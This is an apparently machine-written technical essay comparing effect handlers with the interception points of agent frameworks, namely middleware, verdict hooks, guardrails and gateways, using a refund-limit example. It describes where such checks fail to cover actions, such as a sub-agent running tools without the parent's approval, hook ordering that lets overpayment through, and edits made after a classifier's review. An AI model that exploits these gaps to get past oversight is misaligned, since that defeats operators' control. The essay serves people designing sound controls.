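# Interception points in AI agent frameworks and tool gateways, compared with effect handlers

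## Effect handlers and the path of an agent's tool call

An effect handler is a programming-language construct that receives a program's requests to act on the world and determines what happens next, including whether and how the program continues. Gordon Plotkin and Matija Pretnar introduced it in 2009 as a generalisation of the exception handler, which catches errors. Several research languages have since built on it.

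An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model, carries out the action the model proposes and sends back the result, until the task ends. Some of those actions move money or delete files, so developers want other code to check them first. Agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and tool gateways (proxies between an agent and the services it uses) therefore offer interception points, where other code can inspect, change or stop an action before or after it happens. The common kinds are middleware, hooks, interrupts and gateways. Each does part of what an effect handler does. Effect handlers are a programming language construct with an exact definition, so comparing each kind with them can show which part.

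### Effects, operations and the refund example

An effect is anything a program does beyond computing a value, such as sending a message, writing a file or charging a card. *Algebraic effects and effect handlers* (Lindley, 2020) describes a program with effects as one that interacts with some context, and represents it as a tree of commands and responses. To flip a stored bit, the program first issues a command to read it. The tree then has one branch for the response "true" and one for "false", and on each branch the program issues a command to store the opposite value.

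Each such request is an operation, which names an effect the program wants without specifying how to carry it out. *Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013) gives every operation a type $\mathsf{op} : \alpha \to \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the type of the data sent with the request and $\beta$ is the type of the answer returned. A refund operation might send an order number and an amount, and get back a receipt or a refusal.

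Take a customer-support agent that looks up an order, refunds 40 dollars and e-mails the customer.

```
function settle(order_id):
    order  = perform lookup_order(order_id)
    result = perform refund(order_id, 40)
    if result is a receipt:
        perform send_email(order.customer, "We have refunded 40 dollars.")
    else:
        perform send_email(order.customer, "A colleague will contact you.")
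    return "done"
```

handle settle("A17") with:
    refund(order_id, amount), rest ->
        if amount <= 100:
            receipt = perform refund(order_id, amount)
            resume rest with receipt
        else:
            resume rest with "refused: over the limit"
```

In a working agent, a language model would choose these steps one at a time, but a fixed script makes the rest of the run visible. When `settle` reaches `perform refund`, it stops before any money has moved. The handler now holds the operation's name, its arguments (order A17, 40 dollars) and `rest`. `rest` is the resumption, which is the computation that remains after the operation, given to the handler as a value. Here it amounts to a function that takes an answer, puts it into `result`, sends one of the two e-mails and returns "done". The theoretical literature calls it the continuation, which *Programming with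 Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (Bauer and Pretnar, 2012) describes as "whatever remains to be computed after the operation".

Unlike an exception handler, an effect handler can resume the program it interrupts. *Handlers in Action* (Kammar, Lindley and Oury, 2012) shows the difference with a small program that reads a stored number, raises an error if the number is zero and otherwise divides 42 by it. An exception handler around the program can catch the error and return 0. An effect handler can also catch the read, supply 1 as the number and let the program continue, so the division gives 42.

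### What a handler can do with the rest of the run

The handler in the refund example answers and resumes by requesting the real refund and passing the receipt to `rest`. It could also invent a receipt. Plotkin and Pretnar's simplest example of this kind answers every read of a stored value with 20, whatever the store contains, and the program continues with that value. Another of their handlers lets a fixed number of characters print, then drops the rest while still returning the normal reply to each print request. It carries a count from one request to the next, and a handler could enforce a daily refund budget the same way. But if it drops refunds and still returns normal replies, the customer reads about money that never arrived. That behaviour is useful for testing in a simulation that also suppresses the e-mails, but unwanted in production.

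Most effect-handler languages do not rule out the false receipt. In Plotkin and Pretnar's theory, equations specify how operations behave, and a correct handler must respect them, though whether a given handler does so may be undecidable. Later implementations mostly omit the equations, so a handler for `refund` can do anything that produces an answer of the right type.

The handler's `else` branch refuses the call and resumes with an error. This works only because the answer's type includes refusals and `settle` checks the result. If `refund` could return only receipts, the handler could not refuse and resume without returning a false receipt. For an agent, the refusal usually becomes text that the model reads on its next turn, and the model may then apologise, escalate to a person, or try something else.

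A handler stops the run for good by never calling `rest`. The handler's own result then becomes the result of the whole handled block, and neither e-mail is sent. Exceptions are the special case in which the handler can only stop, because the answer type of "raise an error" is empty and there is no value to resume with. Stopping does not undo earlier effects. The order lookup has already happened, and if the handler had stopped the run one step later, at the e-mail, the refund would have happened too. Bauer and Pretnar describe a transaction handler that avoids this problem for stored data. It keeps all writes in a temporary copy and commits them only if the computation finishes, so a program that sets a variable to 23 and then fails leaves the variable unchanged. This works only if the handler can hold back the effect, which it cannot do once the bank has made a payment.

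A handler can also resume later. The resumption is a value, so the handler can put it in a list, do other work, and call it when an answer arrives. Bauer and Pretnar build a scheduler for several threads this way. Whenever a thread yields, the handler puts the thread's resumption at the back of a queue and runs the one at the front. A refund handler could store `rest`, ask a supervisor, and resume the next morning. In Eff, the language that Bauer and Pretnar designed, the stored resumption is kept in the running interpreter's memory, so it would be lost if the process restarted overnight.

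A handler can also resume twice. Bauer and Pretnar's program picks $x$ as 10 or 20 and $y$ as 0 or 5, and returns $x - y$. Their handler meets each choice by running the resumption once with "true" and once with "false", and collects the results: 10, 5, 20 and 15. This is useful for search, since the program can explore every branch without containing any search code. With `settle`, resuming twice would send two e-mails. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which labels agent tools by what a call does to the world, counts moving a calendar event or cancelling an order as idempotent, meaning that a repeat changes nothing further, while repeating an e-mail sends a second one. Many systems avoid the issue by allowing only one-shot handlers, which resume at most once. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) does this in its main design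 for Python scripts that call language models.

Running a resumption again does not undo changes made outside the handler, which matters for any agent that retries from an earlier point. Bauer and Pretnar solve the eight queens puzzle (place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another) with a handler that backtracks by calling a stored resumption with a different row. When the list of placed queens is kept outside the backtracking handler, the search fails, because going back to an earlier choice does not take the later queens off the board. Moving the list inside the handler fixes this, because the resumption restores the state inside the handler along with the program's place in its code.

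### Nesting, forwarding and scope

The handler's clause for `refund` itself performs `refund`. This does not loop, because a clause runs outside its own handler: the operations it performs go outward to the next handler around it. The resumption, by contrast, stays inside. Kammar, Lindley and Oury, in *Handlers in Action*, the full paper that followed the talk, put both facts into one rule, given here in slightly simplified notation:

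$$\mathsf{handle}\ \big(\mathsf{op}\ V\ (\lambda x.\,M)\big)\ \mathsf{with}\ H \;\longrightarrow\; N\,\big[\,V/p,\ \ (\lambda x.\ \mathsf{handle}\ M\ \mathsf{with}\ H)/k\,\big]$$

On the left, a program under the handler $H$ requests the operation $\mathsf{op}$ with argument $V$, and $\lambda x.\,M$ is what it will do with the answer $x$. On the right stands $N$, the code of the handler's clause, with the argument filled in for $p$ and the resumption for $k$. The resumption contains $H$ again, so the handler also receives the program's second refund request, and its tenth. Nothing wraps $N$ itself. (Kammar and colleagues call this a deep handler. A shallow handler covers a single operation, and the programmer has to reinstall it by hand.)

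The refund handler has no clause for `lookup_order` or `send_email`, so those requests pass to the next handler outward, and so on to the top level of the program. This is called forwarding. In Eff, built-in code at the top level performs the real reading and writing. Forwarding lets one developer write a handler for spending limits, another write one for e-mail, and a third stack them without editing either.

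The order of handlers in the stack can change the result. Hillerström and Lindley show this in *Liberating Effects with Rows and Handlers* with the game of Nim, in which two players take turns removing one to three sticks and whoever takes the last stick wins. One handler supplies the moves, and it has the player Bob take every remaining stick in one turn. A second handler checks whether each move is legal. When the checker is on the inside, closest to the game, it receives each request for a move, passes it outward, inspects the reply and catches Bob cheating. If the two handlers are swapped, Bob wins, because the inner handler answers every request itself and the checker never receives one. A refund limit would likewise do nothing if it were placed outside a handler that pays refunds itself.

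A handler's scope is everything that runs inside the handled block. If `settle` calls a helper function, which calls a library written without refund limits in mind, the handler still receives any `refund` operation that the library performs. Scope depends on what is called at run time, not on who wrote the code or which file it is in, and it ends when the block ends. Bauer and Pretnar warn that a program can put a reference to stored data in a function and pass that function out of the block, where the handler for that data no longer applies. Similarly, a thread scheduler has to wrap itself around each thread it starts, or the new thread's requests go unhandled.

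### The effect row

Some languages check part of this before the program runs. The effect row is the part of a function's type that lists the operations the function may leave unhandled. In a notation close to Hillerström and Lindley's, `settle` has the type

`(OrderId) {lookup_order, refund, send_email | e} -> Text`

where `e` stands for further operations that the surroundings may add. A row with such a variable is open, and a row without one is closed. A handler that answers refunds by itself removes `refund` from the row of the block it surrounds. The handler in the example performs `refund` again in its own clause, so for that block the entry stays.

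Effect handlers came before row checking. In 2012, Eff's types did not describe effects, so a programmer learned of a missing handler from a run-time message. *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (Bauer and Pretnar, 2013) defined an effect system for a simplified version of Eff and proved it safe, with a machine-checked version of the proof. Kammar and colleagues report anecdotally that adding effect types to an early version of their Haskell library exposed several bugs in their own test examples.

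A closed row without `refund` therefore guarantees that a function cannot request a refund, but only if `refund` is the sole way to reach the payment system. Links, the web programming language in which Hillerström and Lindley work, groups input and output, randomness and non-termination under one label, "wild", and in the implementation they describe, no handler can intercept those effects. So even a language built around effect rows may leave its most ordinary effects to the interpreter. The row also doesn't record arguments, so a function that refunds 40 dollars has the same type as one that refunds 40,000.

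### One tool call, from model output to payment

Agent developers rarely write `perform`. They write ordinary functions, register them as tools and let a model choose among them. *What can agents actually do?* stresses that the model does not call the tools itself. The program sends the tools' descriptions to the model with every request, and the model replies with either plain text or a recommendation, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments. The program then decides whether and how to act on the recommendation. It may refuse because the tool has run too often recently, or because the user lacks permission for the tool or for those particular arguments. If it goes ahead, it runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The essay's examples include requiring human approval for refunds above 100 dollars, and having the refund tool take a specific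 purchase instead of an amount so that nobody can persuade the agent to refund too much.

For the 40-dollar refund, the path looks like this.

| Stage | What happens to the refund | What can sit here |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model generates the tool name `refund` and its arguments as text | Hooks that check the model's reply |
| Parsing | The framework turns the text into a structured call and compares the arguments with the tool's declared format | Format checks |
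| Dispatch | The framework finds the code registered under that name | Verdict hooks before the call; interrupts; the outer edge of middleware; gateways, when the tool lives on a separate server |
| Tool code | The function builds a request to the payment provider | Middleware surrounds this stage but does not see inside it |
| Network or operating system | The request leaves the process and the provider moves the money | Network proxies and operating-system controls |
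| Result | The framework adds the receipt to the conversation and calls the model again | Hooks after the call; middleware on its way out |

Middleware is a function that wraps the tool call. It receives the request and a function that executes it. A verdict hook is a function that the framework calls at a fixed point and that returns allow, deny, ask or change, but doesn't run the tool call itself. An interrupt saves the state of the run and waits for outside input, usually a human decision. A gateway is a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call tools on separate servers. The gateway sits between the agent and the server, which runs the tool code.

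A model's tool call resembles an effect operation because it is a named request with arguments that does not specify how to carry it out. The agent loop acts as the handler, and the resumption consists of adding the answer to the conversation and calling the model again. Much of that resumption is plain text, so it is easy to store, copy or run twice.

An interceptor at dispatch resembles an effect handler only until the tool's code starts running. It receives the call to `refund` with order A17 and 40 dollars, but it does not receive the effects inside the function body. `refund` contacts the payment provider through an ordinary function call, which reaches no handler. The same is true if the function also writes a log file or notifies a third party. In a language with effect handlers, the function body would perform these effects as operations too, and the same handler could receive them.

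In computer security, complete mediation means that every effect of a given kind passes through the check. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the classic wording, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Whether mediation is complete depends on which kind of effect is meant. A hook at dispatch may completely mediate calls to the `refund` tool but not refunds themselves, if the agent also has a general-purpose tool that can reach the payment provider.

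### Six questions for any interception point

1. Which actions become requests? In Eff, printing to the screen is an operation that a handler can intercept, and in Links it is not. Among agent systems the answer ranges from every tool call, through calls to tools registered in a particular way, to nothing but the messages bound for a remote server.

2. What may the interceptor do with the rest of the run? An effect handler holds the resumption and can use any of the options above. An interceptor that only returns "allow" or "deny" leaves the resumption with the framework, which then settles what a denial means for the run.

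3. Whom does it cover? Agents start other agents, and a sub-agent is in the position of the new thread in Bauer and Pretnar's scheduler. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, which proposes a language for agent programs, cite a report about the agent Goose in which a parent session required approval for sensitive tools. The sub-agent that it delegated to had started in automatic mode and ran its tool calls without sending any approval request to the parent's client.

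4. How do several combine? Nested handlers have a definite order, and the program text shows it. Where a framework collects hooks from several configuration files, someone has to find out which runs first, whether a later one sees the changes an earlier one made, and what happens when one allows a call that another denies.

5. Which checks take place before the program runs? An effect row bounds what a function may request. It does not fix the order: in one of Tan and colleagues' examples, moving a write ahead of the approval it needs changes neither the types nor the row. Their comparison lists no checked effect bounds at all for LangGraph, AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Strands, four widely used agent frameworks, though the comparison comes from people arguing for a language of their own.

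6. What record remains? Kammar and colleagues write a handler that inserts a log entry before every write and otherwise leaves the program unchanged, and they note that in the wrong position in the stack it logs nothing. Types lose information as well. Once a handler has dealt with an operation, an ordinary effect row no longer mentions it, so a dry run that swallows an unapproved write looks from outside like a program that never asked to write. Tan and colleagues keep a separate ordered summary of requests for this reason. A good record also allows checks afterwards: *Small agents should know what their tools do* compares recorded tool calls with the declared effect of each tool, without a second model as judge, and counts 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends by its base model on one set of test tasks.

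## Middleware that wraps a tool call

Of the interception points in agent frameworks, middleware looks most like an effect handler in code, since it receives both a request and a function. In LangChain, an open-source agent framework, the middleware around a tool call is `wrap_tool_call`. The reference page, LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*, gives a signature that shortens to this:

```python
wrap_tool_call(request, handler) -> ToolMessage | Command
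```

`request` contains the model's tool call, the tool itself and the agent's current state. `handler` takes a request and runs the tool. Despite its name, it is not an effect handler. The middleware returns either a `ToolMessage`, which is the result the model reads on its next turn, or a `Command`, which can update the agent's stored state.

A refund limit takes a few lines:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
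def refund_limit(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "refund" and call["args"]["amount"] > 100:
        return ToolMessage(content="refused: over the limit",
                           tool_call_id=call["id"])
    return handler(request)
```

For the 40-dollar refund, this function calls `handler` once and returns the receipt. For a 400-dollar refund, it never calls `handler`, so no money moves and the model receives a refusal. A wrapper can also call `handler` several times, which LangChain's *Custom middleware* recommends for retries.

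This is enough for a good deal of useful work. LangChain supplies a retry wrapper that by default makes up to two further attempts after a failure, three in total. A caching wrapper can return a saved order for `lookup_order` without running the tool, and a redacting wrapper can run the tool and delete the customer's card number before the model reads the result. A wrapper can also make the result up. LangChain has a tool emulator that gets a language model to produce the results, for every tool unless the developer names particular ones. (A further piece of LangChain middleware waits for a person to approve, edit or reject a call, but it needs saved state to do so.)

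### The function passed in and the resumption

The refund handler in the first example ran `receipt = perform refund(...)` and then `resume rest with receipt`. In middleware, `handler(request)` corresponds to the first step and `return` to the second. `handler`, the function that the middleware receives, therefore runs the tool and any other middleware between this wrapper and the tool. It finishes when the tool returns. The resumption starts only then, and it covers the e-mail to the customer, every later model call and the final "done".

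To state this exactly, let $\alpha$ be the type of the request, $\beta$ the type of the tool's answer and $\rho$ the type of the whole run's result.

$$\text{middleware}:\quad \alpha \times (\alpha \to \beta) \;\to\; \beta$$

$$\text{effect-handler clause}:\quad \alpha \times (\beta \to \rho) \;\to\; \rho$$

Middleware around a tool call receives a function that takes a request and returns an answer, so it has no access to the run's final result. An effect handler does have access, because it receives a function that takes an answer and returns the final result.

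Apart from exceptions and `Command`, a developer could rewrite any such middleware as a tail-resumptive effect-handler clause, which computes an answer and then resumes exactly once, as its last step. A clause that does anything else with the resumption has no equivalent in this kind of middleware.

A wrapper that never calls `handler` skips the tool, but the agent continues. To stop the run, the wrapper can raise an exception, which propagates unless the developer has configured the framework to handle tool errors. LangChain also has simpler hooks that run before or after a model call. These can return a `jump_to` value that sends the run to its end, to the tools or back to the model, but they can't send it anywhere else.

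Middleware can't run the rest of the conversation twice either. It can call the refund tool twice, but it returns only one answer for the agent to continue from. To compare how the agent behaves after a receipt and after a refusal, a developer would have to copy the conversation and start a second run from outside the middleware.

Having to wait for a reply is less of a disadvantage for a wrapper, compared with an effect handler, than it first appears. An asynchronous wrapper can wait an hour for a supervisor's reply while the process does other work. If the process restarts, the waiting run is lost, but so is a stored resumption in Eff.

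The loss I would expect developers to notice most is code that runs after the rest of the run. An effect handler can contain this clause:

```
refund(order_id, amount), rest ->
    receipt = perform refund(order_id, amount)
    outcome = resume rest with receipt
    if outcome is a failure:
        perform cancel_refund(receipt)
    return outcome
```

The line after `resume` runs once everything else has finished, and the receipt is still in a local variable. A tool wrapper has already returned by then. In LangChain, a developer could get a similar result by saving the receipt in the agent's state and cancelling the refund in an `after_agent` hook, which runs once when the agent completes. The logic is then split between two functions, which must both use the same place in the state for the receipt.

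### Microsoft's wrapper and Google's callbacks

Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for .NET and Python, uses the same basic design. In .NET, the developer's function receives a context object and a function called `next`, and returns a result (Microsoft, *Agent Middleware*). Jesse Liberty's blog post *ChatClient Middleware vs. Agent Middleware* (2026) uses such a function to log the web searches of one agent in a group. The wrapper covers only that agent, and the others need no changes.

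In the Python version, all the middleware around a call shares one context object, so `call_next()` takes no arguments and the middleware reads the tool's result from `context.result`. A wrapper that lowers a refund from $400 to $100 changes that object in place. If an outer logger reads the arguments only after `call_next()` returns, it will record $100 instead of the $400 in the model's original call.

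Microsoft also lets function middleware end the loop. In .NET, setting `Terminate` to true stops the framework from sending the tool results back to the model. Microsoft warns that the chat history may then contain a function call with no result, which can make it unusable for further runs. An effect handler that drops a resumption doesn't cause this problem because nothing will call that resumption again, whereas an agent's conversation often continues the next day.

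Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) splits the wrapper into separate callbacks. According to Google's *Types of Callbacks*, `before_tool_callback` receives the tool, its arguments and context. If it returns `None`, the framework runs the tool. If it returns a dictionary, the framework skips the tool and uses the dictionary as the result. Afterwards, `after_tool_callback` can replace a successful result, and `on_tool_error_callback` can turn an exception into an ordinary result.

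No callback receives a function that runs the rest of the tool call, so work that a LangChain wrapper does in one function takes two callbacks. The first callback, which runs before the tool, receives the tool object and could in principle run it directly, but that would bypass the remaining callbacks. For caching, Google's *Design Patterns and Best Practices for Callbacks* has the first callback look for a saved result under a key, and the second save the result under the same key if the tool had to run.

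Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* describes a plugin that intercepts a tool's failure and gives the model guidance on correcting the request before the next attempt. By default, it allows three retries, for at most four attempts. Each retry takes another model turn, unlike calling `handler` again, but it gives the model a chance to correct the request. If a refund failed because the order number was wrong, a wrapper that repeats the same request will fail every time, while the model may fix the number. After a timeout, the request needs no correction, so calling `handler` again avoids an unnecessary model turn.

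A wrapper is more general than separate "before" and "after" hooks. The default middleware in NVIDIA's agent toolkit is a wrapper that runs a "before" hook, then the inner call, then an "after" hook. A developer who needs caching or retries can override the whole sequence.

Both designs allow misleading answers because nothing checks whether an answer is true, as with a refund handler that invents receipts. In one of Google's samples, the model asks for the capital of Canada, the callback changes the argument to France, and the tool returns Paris. Another sample blocks a call by returning a sentence about the block in the `result` field, where a city name would normally be. A language model can read that sentence, but ordinary code would treat it as the name of a city.

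### Around advice

Middleware is more like aspect-oriented programming than like an effect handler. Aspect-oriented programming, which researchers at Xerox PARC developed in the 1990s, lets programmers attach code to many places in a program without editing each one. AspectJ, an extension of Java and the best-known aspect-oriented language, calls the attached code advice. "Before" advice runs before a chosen method call, "after" advice runs after it, and "around" advice runs in its place.

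In AspectJ, around advice can call `proceed`, which runs the original method and any remaining advice. It may call `proceed` once, several times or never, with the original arguments or new ones, and it may return a value of its own. `wrap_tool_call` works almost exactly the same way, with `handler` in place of `proceed`. Google's callbacks resemble before and after advice, but the callback that runs before a tool call can replace the call with a substitute result, whereas AspectJ's before advice can prevent a call only by throwing an exception.

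AspectJ and agent middleware differ in which calls they can intercept. An AspectJ programmer selects calls with a pattern, which can match the HTTP request inside `refund` as well as the call to `refund` itself, provided the AspectJ tools have processed that code. Agent middleware does not intercept calls made inside a tool's code. If the body of `refund` calls `send_email` directly, the wrapper does not run for that call, even if the developer has also registered `send_email` as a tool.

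### A retry and a budget in two orders

LangChain nests wrappers in list order, with the first one outermost. If two wrappers affect each other, their order can change the result of a tool call, such as how much money it withdraws from an account.

Suppose one wrapper retries a failed refund, for up to three attempts. Another keeps a daily refund budget of 100 dollars:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def budget(request, handler):      # refund calls only, for brevity
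    amount = request.tool_call["args"]["amount"]
    if ledger.spent + amount > 100:
        return refusal(request)
    ledger.spent += amount         # count before paying
    return handler(request)
```

The agent requests the 40-dollar refund. The payment provider pays it, but the reply times out, so the tool reports a failure. The same thing happens on every attempt.

| Attempt | Budget outside retry: counted | Budget outside retry: paid | Budget inside retry: counted | Budget inside retry: paid |
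|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 80 (refused) | 80 |

With `[budget, retry]`, the budget check runs once and counts 40 dollars, but the retry wrapper it calls makes the payment three times. With `[retry, budget]`, the check runs on each attempt and blocks the third because it would bring the total to 120 dollars.

With the first ordering, the overpayment grows if the agent reports the failure to the model and the model requests the refund again. The budget then counts 80 dollars, but the retry wrapper makes three more payments, for a total of 240 dollars. The budget would not refuse a request from the model until the third.

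LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first in the list, which makes it outermost. This is sensible for a check that should reject bad requests before anything else happens, but for a budget check it produces the 120-dollar result. Microsoft's rules can produce the same result because middleware registered on the agent wraps middleware added for a single run. A retry wrapper added for one run therefore ends up inside a budget check that covers all runs.

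The order of effect handlers matters too, as the cheating player in the game of Nim showed. With either handlers or middleware, the budget check has to sit between the code that repeats the payment and the payment system. Middleware surrounds the tool and requests travel inward, so the budget belongs inside the retry. The order is reversed for effect handlers. A retry handler would perform `refund` up to three times, and each request would travel outward, so the budget belongs outside the retry.

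The better order also depends on when the budget wrapper updates its count and where it stores it. If the wrapper counts a refund only after `handler` returns a receipt, the timeouts keep it from counting anything, and the agent pays 120 dollars in either order. The same happens if the wrapper reports its spending through the `Command` it returns, since an attempt that ends in an exception returns no `Command`. LangChain documents a related rule for wrappers around model calls, which is that the framework discards the state updates from earlier calls when an outer wrapper calls `handler` again. This is right for messages that a failed attempt added to the conversation, but a record of money spent has to survive the retry, so the ledger in the example must be stored outside the agent's state and updated immediately.

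Built-in limits also need checking, because they may not count every retry. LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware* counts the tool calls in the message history. A retry wrapper repeats the tool without a new request from the model, so three attempts would presumably count as one call. Google's retry plugin involves the model in every attempt. If each attempt is a new tool call, as the design suggests, a budget check in a before callback would run on every attempt and stop the third. Without a budget, the plugin's four attempts could pay 160 dollars.

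Even with the better ordering, a customer who was owed 40 dollars receives 80. Since the retry wrapper receives the refusal as an ordinary result, the model may also tell the customer that there was no refund. Preventing the second payment requires support from the payment provider. Many accept an idempotency key, an identifier sent with each request that lets the service recognise a repeat and return the original receipt. All three attempts must use the same key, so the code has to choose it outside the retry wrapper.

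### When callbacks skip one another

Google's framework runs callbacks in order instead of nesting them this way, and it stops at the first one that returns a result. Google also has plugins, which are sets of callbacks that apply to every agent under one runner (the component that executes the agents). According to Google's *Plugins*, plugin callbacks run before an agent's own callbacks, and if a plugin returns a result, the framework skips the remaining plugins and the agent's callbacks for that event.

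This suits a company-wide refusal, since no individual agent can overrule it. It suits logging less well, because if a caching plugin comes before a logging plugin and finds a saved result, the logger's before callback never runs. In LangChain, a logger inside the caching middleware would also miss that call, but one outside it could record both the request and the result.

In Python, a developer might return `{}` from a before callback to mean "no objection", but ADK runs the tool only if the final value is `None`. If that value is `{}`, ADK skips the tool and gives the model an empty result. In an agent's own list of before callbacks, an empty dictionary lets the next callback run, and a later result can replace it. Among plugins, any value other than `None` ends the chain.

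### Effects inside the middleware

Middleware can have its own effects. LangChain's monitoring example prints each tool's name and arguments. A production version would probably send them to a logging service, and for `lookup_order` the log might include personal data. The wrapper makes that network request through an ordinary function call, not a tool call, so other wrappers in the list will not intercept it, even if they redact data or block network tools.

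An effect handler's clause can send its log entry as an operation, so an outer handler can redact it, count it or discard it during a test. AspectJ can do nearly the same, since advice can apply to calls made inside other advice. Advice can also apply to its own calls, so programmers have to exclude those to avoid an endless loop.

The tool emulator prevents the real refund, but it needs a language model to write the fake receipt. If that model runs on a remote service, the test still sends data over the network. Faking tool results is therefore narrower than a dry run of a whole program, in which the developer replaces every effect.

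The order of the wrappers also changes these hidden effects. A logger inside the retry wrapper sends three entries for the 40-dollar refund, while a logger outside it sends one. Google recommends making a callback's external effects idempotent where possible, because the framework or the application may retry. It also advises against slow network calls in callbacks, because callbacks run synchronously in the agent's loop and a slow call delays it.

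A budget check can't easily follow that last piece of advice if several agents share one budget, because the ledger must be in a database they can all reach. If the database is down, the wrapper can refuse the refund or pay it without checking. Both Google and LangChain tell developers not to let errors in this code crash the agent. A logger can catch the error and continue, but a budget check that does this removes the limit for as long as the database is down, so the wrapper should return a refusal instead.

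## Guardrails and hooks that return a verdict

If a verdict hook crashes because, say, a budget database is down, the framework determines whether a refund still goes ahead, since the framework runs the tool. A middleware function runs the tool itself, so whoever writes the middleware decides what happens.

With $\alpha$ again the type of the request and $\beta$ the type of the tool's answer, verdict hooks look roughly like this:

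$$\text{before the call}:\quad \alpha \;\to\; \{\text{allow},\ \text{deny}(\textit{reason}),\ \text{ask},\ \text{change}(\alpha)\}$$

$$\text{after the call}:\quad \alpha \times \beta \;\to\; \{\text{keep},\ \text{replace}(\beta)\}$$

A verdict hook receives only data, while middleware and effect-handler clauses also receive a function they can call. A developer can rewrite a verdict hook as middleware in a few lines, but can't rewrite a retry wrapper as a verdict hook, because a hook has no verdict that means "run the tool up to three times".

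### One refund under each kind of check

| Check | When it runs | What it receives | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI input guardrail | At the start of a run | The user's input | Continue, or stop the run |
| OpenAI output guardrail | After the last agent finishes | The final output | Continue, or stop the run |
| OpenAI tool guardrail | Before or after a function tool | The call, and afterwards its output | Allow, substitute a message, or stop the run |
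| Claude Code `PreToolUse` hook | Before a tool call | Tool name, arguments, call identifier | Allow, deny, ask, defer, new arguments, or stop the run |
| Claude Code `PostToolUse` hook | After a tool succeeds | Arguments and result | Feedback for the model, a replacement result, or stop the run |
| Claude Agent SDK `canUseTool` callback | When a call still needs permission | Tool name and arguments | Allow or deny |
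| Strands `before_tool_call` handler | Before a tool call | The call, inside an event object | Proceed, deny, guide, confirm or transform |

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail in the OpenAI Agents SDK checks the user's message and sets a flag called `tripwireTriggered`. If the flag is true, the SDK throws an error and the run halts. In the refund example, this check could stop a message meant to talk the agent into a payment. It can't enforce a limit on the amount, because the model hasn't generated the amount yet. An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer in the same way. In this example, that answer is the word "done", which the agent returns after making the payment and sending the e-mail.

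A tool guardrail does receive the refund call:

```typescript
const refundLimit = defineToolInputGuardrail({
  name: "refund_limit",
  run: async ({ toolCall }) => {
    const args = JSON.parse(toolCall.arguments) as { amount: number };
    return args.amount > 100
      ? ToolGuardrailFunctionOutputFactory.rejectContent("refused: over the limit")
      : ToolGuardrailFunctionOutputFactory.allow();
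  },
});
```

The guardrail allows a 40-dollar refund. If it rejects a 400-dollar refund, the SDK skips the tool and returns the refusal to the model. The guardrail could also throw an exception and end the run, but it can't return a verdict that lowers the amount to 100 dollars.

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and developers can build other agents on the same software with the Claude Agent SDK. The hooks that Anthropic documents can be shell scripts, web endpoints, tools on an MCP server, prompts to a Claude model or, experimentally, whole sub-agents. If the refund tool is on an MCP server named `payments`, a `PreToolUse` hook receives the tool name `mcp__payments__refund` along with the order number and the amount. To refuse the 400 dollars, a script prints:

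```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "refused: over the limit"
  }
}
```

The script could instead return `updatedInput` with an amount of 100. If it prints nothing and exits normally, it has given no decision, and the refund continues to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. (The answer "defer" saves the call so that another program can collect a decision and resume the session later.)

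A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool returns the receipt. It can replace the receipt with other text, but this changes only what the model reads. By then, the tool has already moved the money, and Claude Code's telemetry has captured the original result.

The permission callback, `canUseTool`, is a function in the application that embeds the agent. It covers fewer calls than a `PreToolUse` hook because it runs only for calls that still need permission. If the settings already allow `refund`, the callback never receives the 400-dollar request, so a spending limit belongs in `PreToolUse`.

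In Strands Agents, a developer writes an intervention handler:

```python
class RefundLimit(InterventionHandler):
    name = "refund-limit"

    def before_tool_call(self, event):
        call = event.tool_use
        if call["name"] == "refund" and call["input"]["amount"] > 100:
            return Deny(reason="refused: over the limit")
        return Proceed()
```

Despite the name, this too returns a verdict and holds no resumption. In Strands Agents, `Deny` refuses the call outright, while `Guide` cancels it and gives the model advice for another attempt, such as "refund the item without the shipping cost". `Transform` edits the call before it runs. `Confirm` asks a person to confirm the call, and Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a ready-made handler that asks for confirmation for every tool outside an allow-list.

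### When hooks disagree

Suppose a finance hook wants a person to approve the 40-dollar refund, while a fraud hook refuses it. Claude Code runs the matching hooks in parallel and gives deny precedence over defer, defer over ask, and ask over allow. The refund is therefore refused, regardless of the order in which the hooks finish or appear in the configuration files. This is an advantage over middleware, where swapping the order of a budget wrapper and a retry wrapper changed how much money the agent paid.

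Strands runs its handlers in the order the developer registers them and skips the rest after a `Deny`. If several handlers return `Guide`, the model receives all of their feedback together. OpenAI's tool guardrails also run in sequence. An `allow` passes the call to the next guardrail, and a rejection ends the chain. In all three frameworks, one refusal overrides any number of approvals. In Claude Code, this also applies to the permission system. Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* points out that a hook's "deny" holds even in the mode that bypasses permission checks, but its "allow" cannot override a deny rule in the settings.

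Edits are harder to combine than refusals. Suppose the model requests a 90-dollar refund, one hook adds 20 dollars for shipping, and another refuses refunds above 100 dollars. In Strands, the result depends on registration order. If the shipping hook runs first, the limit hook receives 110 dollars and refuses. In the reverse order, the limit hook approves 90 dollars and the agent pays 110. In Claude Code, both hooks receive the model's original request, so the limit hook checks 90 dollars regardless of order and the agent would presumably pay 110. The safe arrangement in Claude Code is to put both steps in one hook.

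The same problem arises in the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, where a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. The server reviews the arguments that the model wrote. If a hook then changes them, the call about to run is no longer the one that was reviewed, so Claude Code can deny it. If the model itself submits exactly the changed version in its next response, Claude Code still runs the hook but discards any further edit.

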